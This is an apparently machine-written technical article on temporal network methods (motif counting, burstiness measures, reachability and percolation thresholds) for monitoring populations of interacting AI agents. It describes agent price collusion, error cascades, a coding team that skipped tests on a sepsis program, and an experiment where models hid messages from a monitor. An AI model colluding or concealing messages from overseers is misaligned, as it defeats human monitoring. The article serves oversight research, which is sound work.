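# Temporal network analysis for monitoring populations of interacting AI agents

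## Agent populations and networks that change over time

Temporal network analysis is the study of records of who interacted with whom, and when. Researchers developed its methods to study phone calls, emails and the contacts that spread disease. AI agents are a newer subject for these methods. An agent is a program that takes actions over time on someone's behalf. It now usually runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that can write messages and operate other software, but trading algorithms and social media bots are agents too.

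AI agents increasingly deal with one another as well as with people, which makes them harder to supervise. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that an AI system may work as intended locally while contributing to significant harm across a network. A supervisor who checks agents one at a time will miss that harm. It is much less clear whether tracking when agents interact and which ones are linked would reveal it.

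### Populations of agents and the records they leave

A population of interacting agents is any set of agents whose actions can affect one another, whether through messages, shared files or a market. The agents can have different owners.

Personal assistants are the most familiar case in late 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, and that they compete with Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an errand in which a Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. If the shop also uses an agent to answer customers, the two agents bargain on behalf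 of different people.

Such errands leave many records in many places. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch page, says that each Dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and takes instructions through ChatGPT, text message, Slack or Teams. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) also describes a new activity view, where users can follow and stop background work, and a plan to give Dots their own email addresses. The records of a single refund could therefore be spread across a mail server, a payment system, a chat history and OpenAI's own machines.

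Teams of coding agents are smaller and more orderly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. Each agent has a queue. When a task or a message from another agent arrives there, the agent wakes, acts, and may post messages to other agents' queues. The agents share no chat history, so they communicate only through the messaging tools or through files in a shared folder. One operator can log everything, which is close to ideal for an analyst.

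Programs also trade and set prices. Simple ones have done so for years. German petrol stations, for example, began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) notes that agents built on language models are beginning to set prices, bid, negotiate and trade for firms. The records these programs leave are mostly orders, trades and posted prices, with many timestamps and little text.

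### Events, and why their order matters

An event is one timestamped interaction, written (sender, receiver, time). A temporal network is a set of agents and the full list of events between them. The corresponding static network leaves out the times and has a link from one agent to another if there was at least one event in that direction. Petter Holme defined both networks this way in *Network reachability of real-world contact sequences* (2004).

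Three agents are enough to show what the static network loses. Suppose that A writes to B once and B writes to C once.

| | 9:00 | 9:05 | Can something pass from A to C? | Static network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First log | A writes to B | B writes to C | Yes | A → B → C |
| Second log | B writes to C | A writes to B | No | A → B → C |

In the first log, B wrote to C after receiving A's message, so B could have passed on what A wrote. In the second, B wrote to C before A's message arrived. The logs differ only in the order of their two events, so their static networks are identical, and each agent sends and receives the same number of messages in both.

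A time-respecting path is a chain of contacts in which each starts after the one before it. Information or disease can pass from one member to another only along such a path, as *Network reachability of real-world contact sequences* observes. The direction of travel can matter even when every contact works both ways. In a four-person example from Holme and Saramäki's *Temporal Networks* (2011), an infection that starts with A never reaches D, but one that starts with D reaches everybody.

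Tracing time-respecting paths is better at ruling out influence than at proving it. If no such path leads from A to C, then A did not influence C through any channel in the log. A path from A through B to C doesn't prove influence, because B may have written to C about something unrelated. An agent can also influence another without sending a message, for example by leaving a note in a shared folder, and an analyst who has only the message log will wrongly rule out that influence.

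The timing of contacts is not always worth modeling either, according to Holme and Saramäki. If each pair interacts at random moments at a steady rate, a static network with weighted links does nearly as well. Timing also adds little if the process of interest runs much faster than the contacts change, as when data packets cross the internet in seconds while its layout hardly changes. Timing matters most when contacts come in clusters and the process responds to clustering. Holme and Saramäki illustrate this with a hypothetical person who receives a dose of a virus at every contact and slowly clears it. Several contacts in quick succession push the concentration over the threshold for illness, whereas the same number spread evenly would leave the person well.

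### Where the methods came from

Disease was an early reason for researchers to consider the order of contacts. *Concurrent partnerships and transmission dynamics in networks*, a 1995 article on HIV cited in *A map of approaches to temporal networks* (2021), concerned sexual partnerships that overlap in time. An infection caught from a person's later partner can reach the earlier one only if the partnerships overlap. Holme and Saramäki credit much of the early theory to computer scientists, who came to the subject through distributed computing. In that field, many machines work in parallel and their results take time to reach each other, so each machine has to cope with information of different ages.

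Data then became available from email servers and phone companies, which record who contacted whom and when. For physical contacts, researchers had long relied on tedious fieldwork in confined places such as offices or fraternities, until the Reality Mining project gave students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology phones whose Bluetooth detected other people nearby. Later projects put radio badges on hospital patients, schoolchildren and conference guests. Holme and Saramäki's review brought together work from disciplines whose researchers had rarely communicated with each other. Because of that separation, a temporal network is also called a temporal graph, time-varying graph or dynamic network, among other names.

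### Collusion, cascades and emergent failures

Agents are coordinated when their actions are statistically dependent, and most coordination is harmless. For example, a thousand shopping agents that all order umbrellas on a wet morning are coordinated because they are all responding to the weather. A supervisor wants to find a narrower kind of coordination.

Collusion is coordination that breaks a rule or harms others to benefit the participants. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three selling agents could each post a price and a short message every turn. By the fifth turn all three were charging 15, and one of them proposed to stay there and "avoid any unnecessary competition". They kept that price through the tenth and final turn. A log of that market would contain a round of messages among the sellers alongside every round of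 identical prices, but the text of the proposal would be enough to identify the collusion without studying the timing.

When agents cannot exchange messages, most of the trace of their interaction disappears. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), language models set prices for four firms and cannot communicate. Each period, every model receives a table of the last 20 periods showing all four firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profit, along with a short plan and a short insight it wrote for itself the period before. Any collusion would leave only four series of prices, with no event between sellers.

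Prices are weak evidence of collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* explains that collusion is defined by how the parties would react to each other, whereas a high price is only an outcome. Prices can also move together without collusion, when each firm is only maximising its current profit. In a two-firm cartel, if one firm undercuts the other, the other must respond with price cuts that make the undercutting unprofitable. A log could show this punishment as one firm's price cut followed closely by another's, but in a cartel that works well nobody undercuts, so there is no punishment to log. Even so, Hammond and colleagues take one study of outcomes as strong evidence of collusion. In that study, Assad and colleagues found, without network analysis, that margins at German petrol stations in markets with two competitors rose by 28% after pricing algorithms were introduced.

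A cascade is a process in which one agent's error, action or message triggers others in turn. Hammond and colleagues recall two simple pricing bots on Amazon that in 2011 kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. The two bots exchanged no messages, but their price changes would still show up in a log as a long alternation, each one following the other's. (A rule against selling any textbook for more than a thousand dollars would have caught it as well.)

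Other cascades leave a log that looks ordinary. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early language model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they asked it the same ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An event log would show the same chain of eight handoffs if every fact had survived. An analyst can use the timing and connections to work out which later versions an error could have reached, but not to detect the error itself.

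An emergent failure is a failure of the group that no single agent's behaviour would show. Srinivasan and colleagues asked their coding team to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They deliberately set a safety goal (catch at least 95% of cases) and a cost goal that no program could meet together, so the team had to decide which to favour. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the model, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases that was, on average, about 59 percentage points lower than that caught by programs the same model built alone. The gap depended heavily on the model and was about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

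None of the agents had a hostile role or a conflicting aim, but the Mythos Preview team ran the finished program on real data less often than the single agent did. The team also less often discovered that the program was missing patients, and less often tried to fix the problem after discovering it. Controlling for these behaviours in a regression reduced the single agent's average advantage over teams on this task from 24 points to about 4.

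The missing test would leave very little trace in a log of events. The agents in this version of the team could not message each other. The manager split the job into eight parts and handed one to each coder, and a safe run would begin with the same eight handoffs. An agent runs a test on a file, so the test is not an interaction between agents. A log of commands would show the gap, but only to an analyst who knew that there ought to be a test, and that analyst could just count tests.

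### The test for timing and wiring

Some failures clearly leave patterns in time, but a supervisor usually already has signals that are easier to obtain, especially the amount of activity and the content of the messages. In several of the cases above, these signals work better than timing and network structure. Any evidence should therefore be judged by whether timing and network structure add anything to the simpler signals early enough for someone to act.

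Patterns of interaction may help reveal problems that monitoring message content misses, since content is sometimes private or too plentiful to read, and agents can disguise it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model watched for hidden messages. GPT-4, released in 2023, got its messages through undetected 26% of the time. Someone who misses the hidden message can still see which two agents communicated and when. Hammond and colleagues therefore want researchers to monitor whole networks, including how often AI systems interact, whether they form clusters, and how central they become. They propose this as a direction for research and cite no case in which such measures detected a problem.

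Lead time, the interval between an alarm and the harm it warns of, is hard to secure when harm spreads quickly. Hammond and colleagues report a simulation by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image, passed along in routine exchanges, could compromise a network of up to a million agents in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, twenty steps would be enough to reach a million. If each step took a minute, an alarm that needs a day's worth of events would come too late. The same alarm might work well against a price cartel that lasts for years, because even a late discovery can end the harm.

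A fair trial would run two detectors on the same events, one using only activity counts and message content, the other also using timing and which agents interact with which. It would set both to produce the same number of false alarms, then compare how many failures each catches and how far in advance. A high score for a network-based detector alone doesn't show that the added information helps, because a plain count of messages might have scored just as high.

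## Counting short patterns and measuring bursts

Message counts ignore the order and spacing of events. Temporal motifs capture the order and which agents interacted, while burstiness captures the spacing. An analyst can compute both from any log of timestamped events without reading the content.

A log of eight messages among four agents will serve as an example:

| Minute | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 40 | 41 |
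|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A → B | B → C | C → A | A → B | B → A | D → C | B → C | A → D |

### Temporal motifs

A temporal motif is a small pattern of events that occur in a fixed order within a time window δ. *Motifs in Temporal Networks* (Paranjape, Benson and Leskovec, 2016) gives the definition that later counting methods build on. A motif with k agents and l events is a sequence (u₁, v₁, t₁), …, (uₗ, vₗ, tₗ) in which the times increase, the last event comes no more than δ after the first, and the events join all k agents into one connected network. Any events in a log that match the sequence count as an instance of the motif, whichever agents are involved and even if other events happen in between.

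With δ = 5 minutes, the example log has one motif instance with three events and three agents. A writes to B at minute 1, B to C at minute 3 and C to A at minute 4, which makes a cycle. The messages at minutes 20, 21 and 22 also fit inside the window, but they involve four agents, and D's message to C shares no agent with the exchange between A and B. With δ = 2 minutes, the log has no three-event motif because the cycle takes three minutes.

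Many more motifs fit in a wider window. At δ = 20, the same eight events contain eleven three-event motifs on two or three agents, including two cycles that share the messages at minutes 3 and 4. Paranjape and colleagues used a one-hour window for their records of human communication because, in most of those records, the median time for a person to take part in three events was close to an hour. Agents that answer within seconds would need a much shorter window.

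In *Tools for Higher-Order Network Analysis*, Benson (2017) uses "motif" for any small pattern, but explains that some researchers reserve the word for patterns that occur significantly more often than in randomised networks. Under Benson's broader definition, a high motif count is not necessarily surprising, so an analyst has to compare it with counts from shuffled versions of the log.

There are 36 motifs with three events and two or three agents. In the stars below, A is the centre, and each event can go into or out of A, so each row has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types.

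| Family | Events in order | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | A→B, A→B, A→B; A→B, A→B, B→A; A→B, B→A, A→B; A→B, B→A, B→A | 4 |
| Star, single event with C first | A–C, A–B, A–B | 8 |
| Star, single event with C second | A–B, A–C, A–B | 8 |
| Star, single event with C third | A–B, A–B, A–C | 8 |
| Triangle | A→B, A→C, B→C; A→B, A→C, C→B; A→B, C→A, B→C; A→B, C→A, C→B; A→B, B→C, A→C; A→B, B→C, C→A; A→B, C→B, A→C; A→B, C→B, C→A | 8 |

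Two of the eight triangles are cycles, but only A→B, B→C, C→A can carry something back to its sender. In A→B, C→A, B→C, agent C writes to A before hearing from B, so nothing A sent can return to it. The example log has a loop of this second kind. Its static network contains A → D → C → A, but C wrote to A at minute 4, D to C at minute 22 and A to D at minute 41.

### How the counting works and what it costs

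The obvious method, checking every set of three events, is impractical for large logs. One log that Paranjape and colleagues studied has 332,000 emails among 986 people at a European research institution, which gives about six quadrillion sets of three.

Their method keeps running totals instead of listing every instance. Take the messages among A, B and C in the example, with δ = 5. After minute 1 the program holds one event, A→B. At minute 3, B→C arrives and extends it to a two-event sequence. At minute 4, C→A completes the cycle, and the program adds one to its final count. By minute 20 all three messages are more than five minutes old. The program subtracts them from the running totals, along with every two-event sequence that began with one of them, but the final count stays at one. The program handles each event only twice, once when it enters the window and once when it leaves.

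For pairs and stars, the running time is proportional to the number of events, m. Triangles take longer because a busy pair of agents may belong to many triangles, and the general method goes through all the pair's events again for each one. In the worst case, the time grows with m times the number of triangles in the static network. A faster version assigns each triangle to its busiest pair and counts all the triangles on that pair together, which reduces the second factor to the square root of the number of triangles. This cut the time for counting triangles in 123 million Bitcoin payments from about seven and a half hours to eight minutes. The methods took less than three and a half hours on two billion phone calls, using a single processor thread.

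*Scalable Motif Counting for Large-scale Temporal Graphs* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a later program that counts all 36 types exactly. It splits the work among many threads and runs up to 538 times as fast as earlier methods. A company with a few dozen agents would not need this speed, because its whole log might fit in a spreadsheet.

The 36 types leave out every pattern with four or more agents, so they can miss how a team delegates work. Any three of the manager's eight handoffs in Srinivasan and colleagues' coding team involve four agents, so the round of delegation contains none of the 36 motifs. Finding larger patterns can take far more computation. Even finding one star-shaped temporal motif is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the star grows. *The Parameterised Complexity of Temporal Motif Counting, and a Lovász-Style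 Isomorphism Theorem* (2026) therefore analyses running time on the assumption that the pattern is much smaller than the network, as it is in practice.

### What the patterns could mean among agents

Most evidence about what motifs mean comes from studies of people. Paranjape and colleagues call communication "blocking" if a person waits for one contact's reply before turning to another. This appears as three events between two people, with at least one in each direction. The pattern was common in text messages and Facebook wall posts. Email was mostly non-blocking, with people sending several messages in a row to different contacts, which forms a star. Private messages on a college social network showed both patterns. Phone calls showed neither, probably because one call holds a whole conversation. Agent logs will hide these patterns in the same way wherever the software records a long session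 as one event.

Two agents messaging back and forth may be negotiating, clearing up an ambiguous instruction, or stuck in a loop of replies. Three unanswered messages in one direction could be retries after a failure. A star of outgoing messages fits a coordinator assigning work and a compromised agent passing on a malicious instruction equally well. A star of incoming messages suggests that several agents report to or depend on the same agent.

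Cycles look more suspicious, though they are common in some systems. Money or a claim that returns to its origin may have been passed around just for show, and an agent could mistake its own false statement for independent confirmation when it comes back. But among the networks that Paranjape and colleagues compared, Bitcoin had by far the highest share of cyclic triangles. They attributed this to the currency's limited supply, because people who make payments must also receive them. A market of shopping and selling agents could also have many cycles without any wrongdoing.

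A change in the mix of motifs may be more useful than a change in any single type. Paranjape and colleagues found that networks from the same domain have similar mixes. A single principal component (one direction of variation in the counts) explained 90% of the differences among four departments' email, while four unrelated networks needed three components. This is some reason to expect an agent system to have a stable profile that a supervisor could learn, though four networks per group is weak evidence. The profile also varies with the time scale. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, patterns that probably reflect discussion with the original poster were relatively common between 5 and 30 minutes. Patterns that suggest one user moving between questions became more common only after 30 minutes.

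Raw motif counts are weak evidence that timing and wiring add information, because they depend heavily on volume. Ten messages from A to B inside one window make 120 instances of the same three-event pair motif. If every agent doubles its rate and nothing else changes, the three-event counts go up about eightfold. A detector that raises an alarm on a jump in motif counts may therefore be detecting a busy hour. Each motif type's share of the total is a better measure, and Paranjape and colleagues mostly use this to compare behaviour.

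### Counting in live streams

A supervisor who wants to intervene needs the counts while events are still arriving. Exact counting normally means holding every event from the last δ in memory, which is easy for a team of nine agents but may not be for a platform with millions. Several works from 2025 and 2026 reduce the memory needed, mostly by keeping only a sample of events.

*Efficient Approximate Temporal Triangle Counting in Streaming with Predictions* (Venturin, Sarpe and Vandin, 2025) presents STEP, a program that estimates the counts of all eight triangle types in one pass. STEP keeps every event that a predictor marks as likely to belong to many triangles, and keeps each other event with probability p. When a new event completes a triangle with two stored events, STEP adds 1 to the count if the predictor marked both stored events, 1/p if it marked only one, and 1/p² if it marked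 neither. These weights make up for the triangles STEP misses, so the estimates are right on average however poor the predictor is, but a good predictor makes them much less noisy.

STEP's own predictor ranks an event by how active its less active participant was within δ before and after it. A live system has no access to later events, so there STEP uses a predictor learned from past data. STEP needed up to 19 times less memory and 200 times less time than earlier methods, and was the only one to give accurate estimates on a network of three billion events. Some programs count exactly in a stream. In a 2026 talk, Venturin and colleagues list one of these, OTTC, among their comparisons, but they say exact methods generally need a lot of memory.

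Estimates of this kind suit common patterns. Suppose p = 0.1 and three quiet agents complete a single cycle. If the predictor marks neither of the first two events, STEP has a 1% chance of detecting the cycle, and if it does, it adds 100 to the estimated count. Venturin and colleagues argue that the events STEP always keeps will cover patterns with low counts. That seems doubtful for a small ring of colluding agents, since a predictor based on activity would miss them. Exact counting is better suited to finding such a ring, perhaps only among agents already under suspicion.

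A sample must also contain triangles with short and long time intervals in their true proportions. *GREAT* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts its sample to achieve this and reports errors about ten times smaller than those of competing methods.

Repeated contact causes another bias. In the college network, 59,800 messages ran along only 20,300 distinct links. *Counting Triangles in Graph Streams with Repeatable and Forgettable Edges* (Chakraborty, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) addresses the simpler task of counting triangles in the static network, with no window and no order. Suppose a program keeps each link with probability 0.1 and records a triangle whenever an arriving event completes one. It will catch some triangles 1% of the time and others 1.9% of the time, because a link that reappears at the right moment gives the program another chance to catch the triangle. The paper's method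 drops a stored triangle whenever one of its links reappears and then checks it again, so that every triangle has the same chance of being caught. The method also handles requests to forget a link, which privacy rules may require.

Many agents post to shared channels, where one message has several readers. If the log splits a message into one event per reader, the events share a timestamp and have no natural order. *Motifs in temporal hypergraphs* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by treating a group interaction as one event, and counts patterns of such events exactly with a sliding window. *ESCHER* (2025) describes a system that updates counts of patterns made up of three related group interactions as the data change. With the window fixed at three consecutive timestamps, the system ran 36 times faster on average than an earlier program, THyMe+.

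For cascades, how a pattern grows may be more informative than its final shape. *Efficient Discovery of Motif Transition Process for Large-Scale Temporal Graphs* (Zheng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracking how motifs develop into other motifs that is 12 to 50 times faster than the best earlier method on ten real datasets. All of these advances concern the speed and accuracy of counting, and they don't show whether a change in the counts would come early enough to stop a cascade.

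### The coefficient of variation and the burstiness parameter

An inter-event time is the gap between two consecutive events. The coefficient of variation (CoV), r, is the standard deviation of these gaps divided by their mean. It is 0 when events are evenly spaced, about 1 when they occur at random at a steady rate, and above 1 when they cluster. Researchers have applied it to people's emails and, more recently, to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

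The burstiness parameter puts r on a scale from −1 to 1:

B = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

A perfectly regular sequence has B = −1, a random one has B = 0, and B approaches 1 as bursts become extreme. B depends only on r, so it adds no information beyond r. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (Kim and Jo, 2016) credits the parameter to *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008). A preprint of the 2008 paper used a different formula on the same scale and found that human activities such as email, phone calls and library loans were strongly bursty. It also found that healthy heartbeats were close to regular, with a value of −0.73.

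The gaps in the example log are 2, 1, 16, 1, 1, 18 and 1 minutes. Their mean is 5.71 and their standard deviation is 7.17, so r is about 1.25 and B about 0.11. By this measure the log is only slightly burstier than chance, although its events clearly fall into three clusters.

The result also depends on whose events the analyst includes. Agent B takes part in five of the eight messages, at minutes 1, 3, 20, 21 and 40. The gaps between these five messages have r = 0.85, which is slightly more regular than random. A population can be bursty even when its members are not, and an alarm set on individual agents would then miss the population's burstiness.

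### Why few events bias the measure

Short logs cannot reach high values of B. Suppose ten events occur in a day. In the most extreme burst, all ten happen at practically the same moment. Kim and Jo join the end of the period to its beginning, so ten events have ten gaps. Nine of these are zero and the tenth is the whole day, so r = 3 and B = 0.5, the highest values ten events can reach. For n events, the highest possible r is √(n − 1).

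B is also off for random sequences, though by much less. Their typical r is √((n − 1)/(n + 1)), slightly below 1, so B is slightly negative instead of 0.

| Events | B of a random sequence | Highest possible B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| 101 | −0.005 | 0.82 |
| 1,001 | −0.0005 | 0.94 |

Kim and Jo's correction stretches the scale so that a regular sequence scores −1, a random one 0 and the most extreme burst 1, whatever the number of events:

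Bₙ = (√(n + 1) · r − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2) · r + √(n − 1))

For the example, n = 8 and r = 1.25 give a corrected value of about 0.29, well above the original 0.11. The exact figure depends on how gaps are counted. The example uses only the seven gaps between its eight events, while the formula includes an eighth gap that runs from the last event round to the first. Setting n to 7 would give 0.31. The correction can't serve as a significance test because it doesn't show how often eight random events would score as high as 0.29.

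The correction matters most when comparing agents, because most agents in a population tend to do little. Kim and Jo tested it on 698 million tweets from 5.5 million accounts. The original B had a clear upper limit for quieter accounts, and the correction removed it. Ranking accounts by the original B would tend to put busy accounts at the top partly because they tweeted more.

Limits on how fast an agent can act further reduce the highest possible r and B. For example, if an agent posts ten times in ten hours and the service requires at least half an hour between posts, the highest possible r is 1.5 instead of 3, and the highest B is 0.2. Kim and Jo give a second formula that accounts for the shortest gap. Without it, a rate limit could make an agent's activity look less bursty than it is.

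### Memory and burst sizes

The order of the gaps does not affect r or B. If the example's gaps are rearranged as 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 16, 18, the log starts fast and then slows down, but r stays the same.

This difference shows up in the memory coefficient, M, which is the correlation between each gap and the next. A positive M means that short gaps tend to follow short ones, and long gaps long ones. M is about −0.52 in the example, because a short gap follows each of the two long ones, and about 0.74 in the rearranged version. With only six pairs of neighbouring gaps, neither value is very reliable.

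A different problem with longer logs is that M can be close to zero even when events are strongly clustered. Karsai and Jo (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, analysed about 1.1 million edits by one of the most active editors of the English Wikipedia. The editor's B was 0.914, which is extremely bursty, but M was only 0.017. From M alone, each gap would seem unrelated to the one before.

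To measure burst sizes, the analyst picks a time window and counts events as part of the same burst as long as each follows the previous one within that window. With a five-minute window, the example has bursts of three, three and two events. If gaps were independent, the chance of a burst would fall by a constant factor with each additional event, and very long bursts would be very rare. The Wikipedia editor's burst sizes instead followed a power law, in which large bursts are much more common.

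*Limits of memory coefficient in measuring correlated bursts* (Jo and Hiraoka, 2018) shows how the two findings fit together. It derives M from the distributions of gaps and burst sizes. Clustering affects M through the share of bursts that contain a single event, compared with the share that independent gaps would produce. The formula then divides by the variance of the gaps. In a bursty log that variance is very large, because a few silences last thousands of times longer than a typical gap, so M shrinks towards zero. For burst sizes like those in mobile phone records, M is near zero almost regardless of how the gaps vary. A supervisor who wants to know whether agents act in long runs should look at burst sizes, measured with more than one window.

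### What can cause a burst

None of these measures identifies the cause of a burst. A timer alone can produce one across a whole population. For example, 100 agents might each run a task on the hour, all within a few seconds, without ever contacting one another. Each agent's actions are almost perfectly regular, with B close to −1, but the combined log has 99 tiny gaps for every long one, which gives an r of about 10 and a B of about 0.82.

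An outside shock would produce gaps between events similar to those in the cascades a supervisor is looking for, where one agent's message sets off replies from the others. For example, when a payment service comes back after an outage, every agent with a purchase waiting may try again at once.

Research on people shows that it is hard to identify the cause of bursts from the gaps between events alone. Karsai and Jo describe two explanations of bursty email. In one, people work through tasks in order of priority, so urgent messages go out quickly and unimportant ones wait a long time. In the other, people write at times set by their daily and weekly routines, and send several messages in each session. Both explanations reproduce the heavy tail of long gaps in real email. Agents with task queues and scheduled jobs could be bursty for both reasons.

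More data can help identify the cause of a burst. Bursts that always start at the same minute of the hour suggest a timer, and a record of outages or price changes can reveal a common shock. To test whether agents are triggering one another, analysts can fit self-exciting models, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. But if a shock went unrecorded, analysts using these models can mistake its effects for agents reacting to each other.

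## Tracing who could have influenced whom

An analyst can start from any message in a log and follow time-respecting paths forwards to find later messages it could have influenced, or backwards to find earlier messages that could have influenced it.

### Reachability forwards and backwards

Many studies of time-respecting paths add a waiting limit, w, which is the longest that influence can survive at an agent before the agent passes it on. A path counts only if no wait along it exceeds w. Kivelä, Cambe and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping temporal-network percolation to weighted, static event graphs*, point out that patients recover, rumours go stale and passengers will wait only a limited time for a connection.

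*Efficient limited-time reachability estimation in temporal networks* (Badie-Modiri, Karsai and Kivelä, 2020) defines an event's out-component as everything that paths from the event can reach, and its in-component as everything from which paths lead to the event. If an operator learns that an agent sent a malicious instruction at noon, the out-component shows which agents the instruction may have affected. If the operator notices the damage first, the in-component shows where it may have started.

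The two can be very different in size. In the eight-message log from the previous section, D's message could have affected only C, because D sent it at minute 22 and C sent nothing after that. The static network contains the path D → C → A → B, which makes D seem able to influence everyone. If influence never expires, any of the first five messages could have contributed to the last one, which A sent to D at minute 41.

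### Building the event graph

Checking every path separately for each value of w would take a long time. Kivelä and colleagues avoid this with an event graph, which turns the problem into one about a static network:

1. Make every event a node.
2. Draw a link from one event to a later one if the first could pass influence to the second. For messages, this means that the receiver of the first is the sender of the second.
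3. Label each link with the delay between the two events.
4. For a given w, remove every link with a delay longer than w. The paths that remain are exactly the time-respecting paths that obey the limit.

The example log gives nine links:

| Message | Later messages it could influence (delay in minutes) | Links left when w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A → B at 1 | B → C at 3 (2); B → A at 21 (20); B → C at 40 (39) | B → C at 3 |
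| B → C at 3 | C → A at 4 (1) | C → A at 4 |
| C → A at 4 | A → B at 20 (16); A → D at 41 (37) | None |
| A → B at 20 | B → A at 21 (1); B → C at 40 (20) | B → A at 21 |
| B → A at 21 | A → D at 41 (20) | None |
| D → C at 22; B → C at 40; A → D at 41 | None | None |

With no limit, A's first message can reach B, C and D. With w = 5, it reaches B at minute 1 and C at minute 3, and returns to A at minute 4. A then sends nothing for 16 minutes, so the influence expires before it can reach D. It can reach D only when w is at least 20.

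The analyst builds the graph once and can then try any w by removing links. The analyst can also set a minimum delay, as Kivelä and colleagues did for flights because passengers need at least about 20 minutes to change planes. For agents, a minimum delay would rule out a link between two messages if the agent sent the second a few milliseconds after the first arrived, before it could have processed the first.

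### The threshold

In a large network, the set that an event can reach grows abruptly as w passes a certain value. Below that value, nearly every chain ends after a few steps. Just above it, some chains continue for as long as the data last and reach a large part of the network. More activity has the same effect as a longer w, because the next contact comes sooner.

Kivelä and colleagues estimate the threshold for a random network in which each member has about k contacts and each pair interacts at random moments, α times per unit of time on average. Contacts work in both directions. After two members interact, either can pass influence to k − 1 others, and the same pair can also interact again. That makes 2k − 1 pairs that can carry it on, and on average αw(2k − 1) interactions follow within the waiting limit. The threshold is where this average reaches one:

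w = 1 / (α(2k − 1))

For k = 9 and α = 1, the formula gives 0.059, while the simulations gave about 0.087. The formula's result is too low because it counts some later contacts more than once when several routes lead to them.

If each agent has nine partners and each pair interacts once an hour, the simulated threshold corresponds to about five minutes. The threshold is longer for one-way messages, because only the receiver can pass anything on. If half of each pair's messages go each way, an agent sends 4.5 messages an hour, and the threshold is about 13 minutes by the same reasoning.

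Physicists call this kind of jump directed percolation. In the standard example, water seeping down through porous rock stops at some depth unless enough passages are open. In a temporal network, time takes the place of depth. *Directed Percolation in Temporal Networks* (Badie-Modiri, Rizi and colleagues, 2023) makes the connection exact for random networks with two-way contacts. The analysis keeps only the first later contact of each of the two participants, since any others are reachable through those. Every contact then has zero, one or two successors, so a spread ends there, continues or branches. At the threshold, branching and ending balance. As a network approaches the threshold from below, the average number of events reached grows in inverse proportion to its distance from the threshold, so a small rise in activity can greatly enlarge the possible damage.

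The derivation assumes that contacts are random and independent. *Directed Percolation in Random Temporal Network Models with Heterogeneities* (2023), a companion paper by the same researchers, relaxes some of these assumptions. It reports simulations of 26 combinations of network shape and contact timing, with up to 131,072 nodes, and all of them behaved consistently with directed percolation. In random networks with an average of eight contacts per node, the threshold was 0.084 of the mean gap between a pair's contacts when contacts came at random, and 0.062 when they were extremely bursty. Less extreme burstiness gave values between 0.080 and 0.087, so burstiness does not always lower the threshold. Bursts can slow a spread down, as earlier work found, and still help short-lived influence travel further, because contacts within a burst follow each other before the influence expires.

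These simulations left out two features that agent systems often have. Each pair's contacts were independent of every other pair's, whereas an agent that receives a task will often contact a third agent as a result. The networks also had no hubs, meaning members with far more links than the rest, such as a coordinator or a popular shopping service. Initial results for some networks with such hubs did not support directed percolation, although the researchers could not simulate them at full size.

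### Thresholds in real networks

*Directed Percolation in Temporal Networks* also reports jumps in four real networks. The last column of the table gives the threshold the researchers estimated for each by treating it as a random network with contacts at random times.

| Network | Size | Observed threshold | Random-network estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flights | 279 airports, 180,112 flights | 470 seconds | 500 seconds |
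| Helsinki public transport | 6,858 stations, 664,138 trips | 670 seconds | 488 seconds |
| Twitter mentions | 17.3 million users, 266 million mentions | 25 minutes | 119 hours |
| Mobile phone calls | 5.2 million users, 325 million calls | 7.5 hours | 22.5 hours |

The estimate is fairly close for the two transport systems, but three times too high for phone calls and almost 300 times too high for Twitter. People who reply to one another and talk within groups evidently keep short-lived influence going far better than their average activity would suggest. This is good evidence that timing and who contacts whom contain information that message volume does not, though the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Agents that converse are likely to resemble Twitter more than a transport system, so an operator should measure the threshold from the log rather than calculate it from message rates.

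Even above the threshold, a spread may not reach everyone. On Twitter, most users could not be reached near the threshold because the network was split into parts that rarely connected in time. The Twitter and phone networks also showed signs of more than one characteristic time scale, so a single value of w may not describe them well.

The threshold also depends on the measure used. Kivelä and colleagues' earlier study put it at about 4 hours 20 minutes for the phone calls, using weakly connected components, which group events if links join them in any direction. In the example log, B's message to C at minute 40 and A's message to D at minute 41 belong to the same component because both can follow from A's first message, yet neither could have influenced the other. These components are quick to compute but give only an upper limit on how far anything can spread, so the resulting threshold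 can be too low. By the same measure, the threshold was about seven days for 42,409 contacts between sex workers and clients in Brazil.

### Estimating reach in large logs

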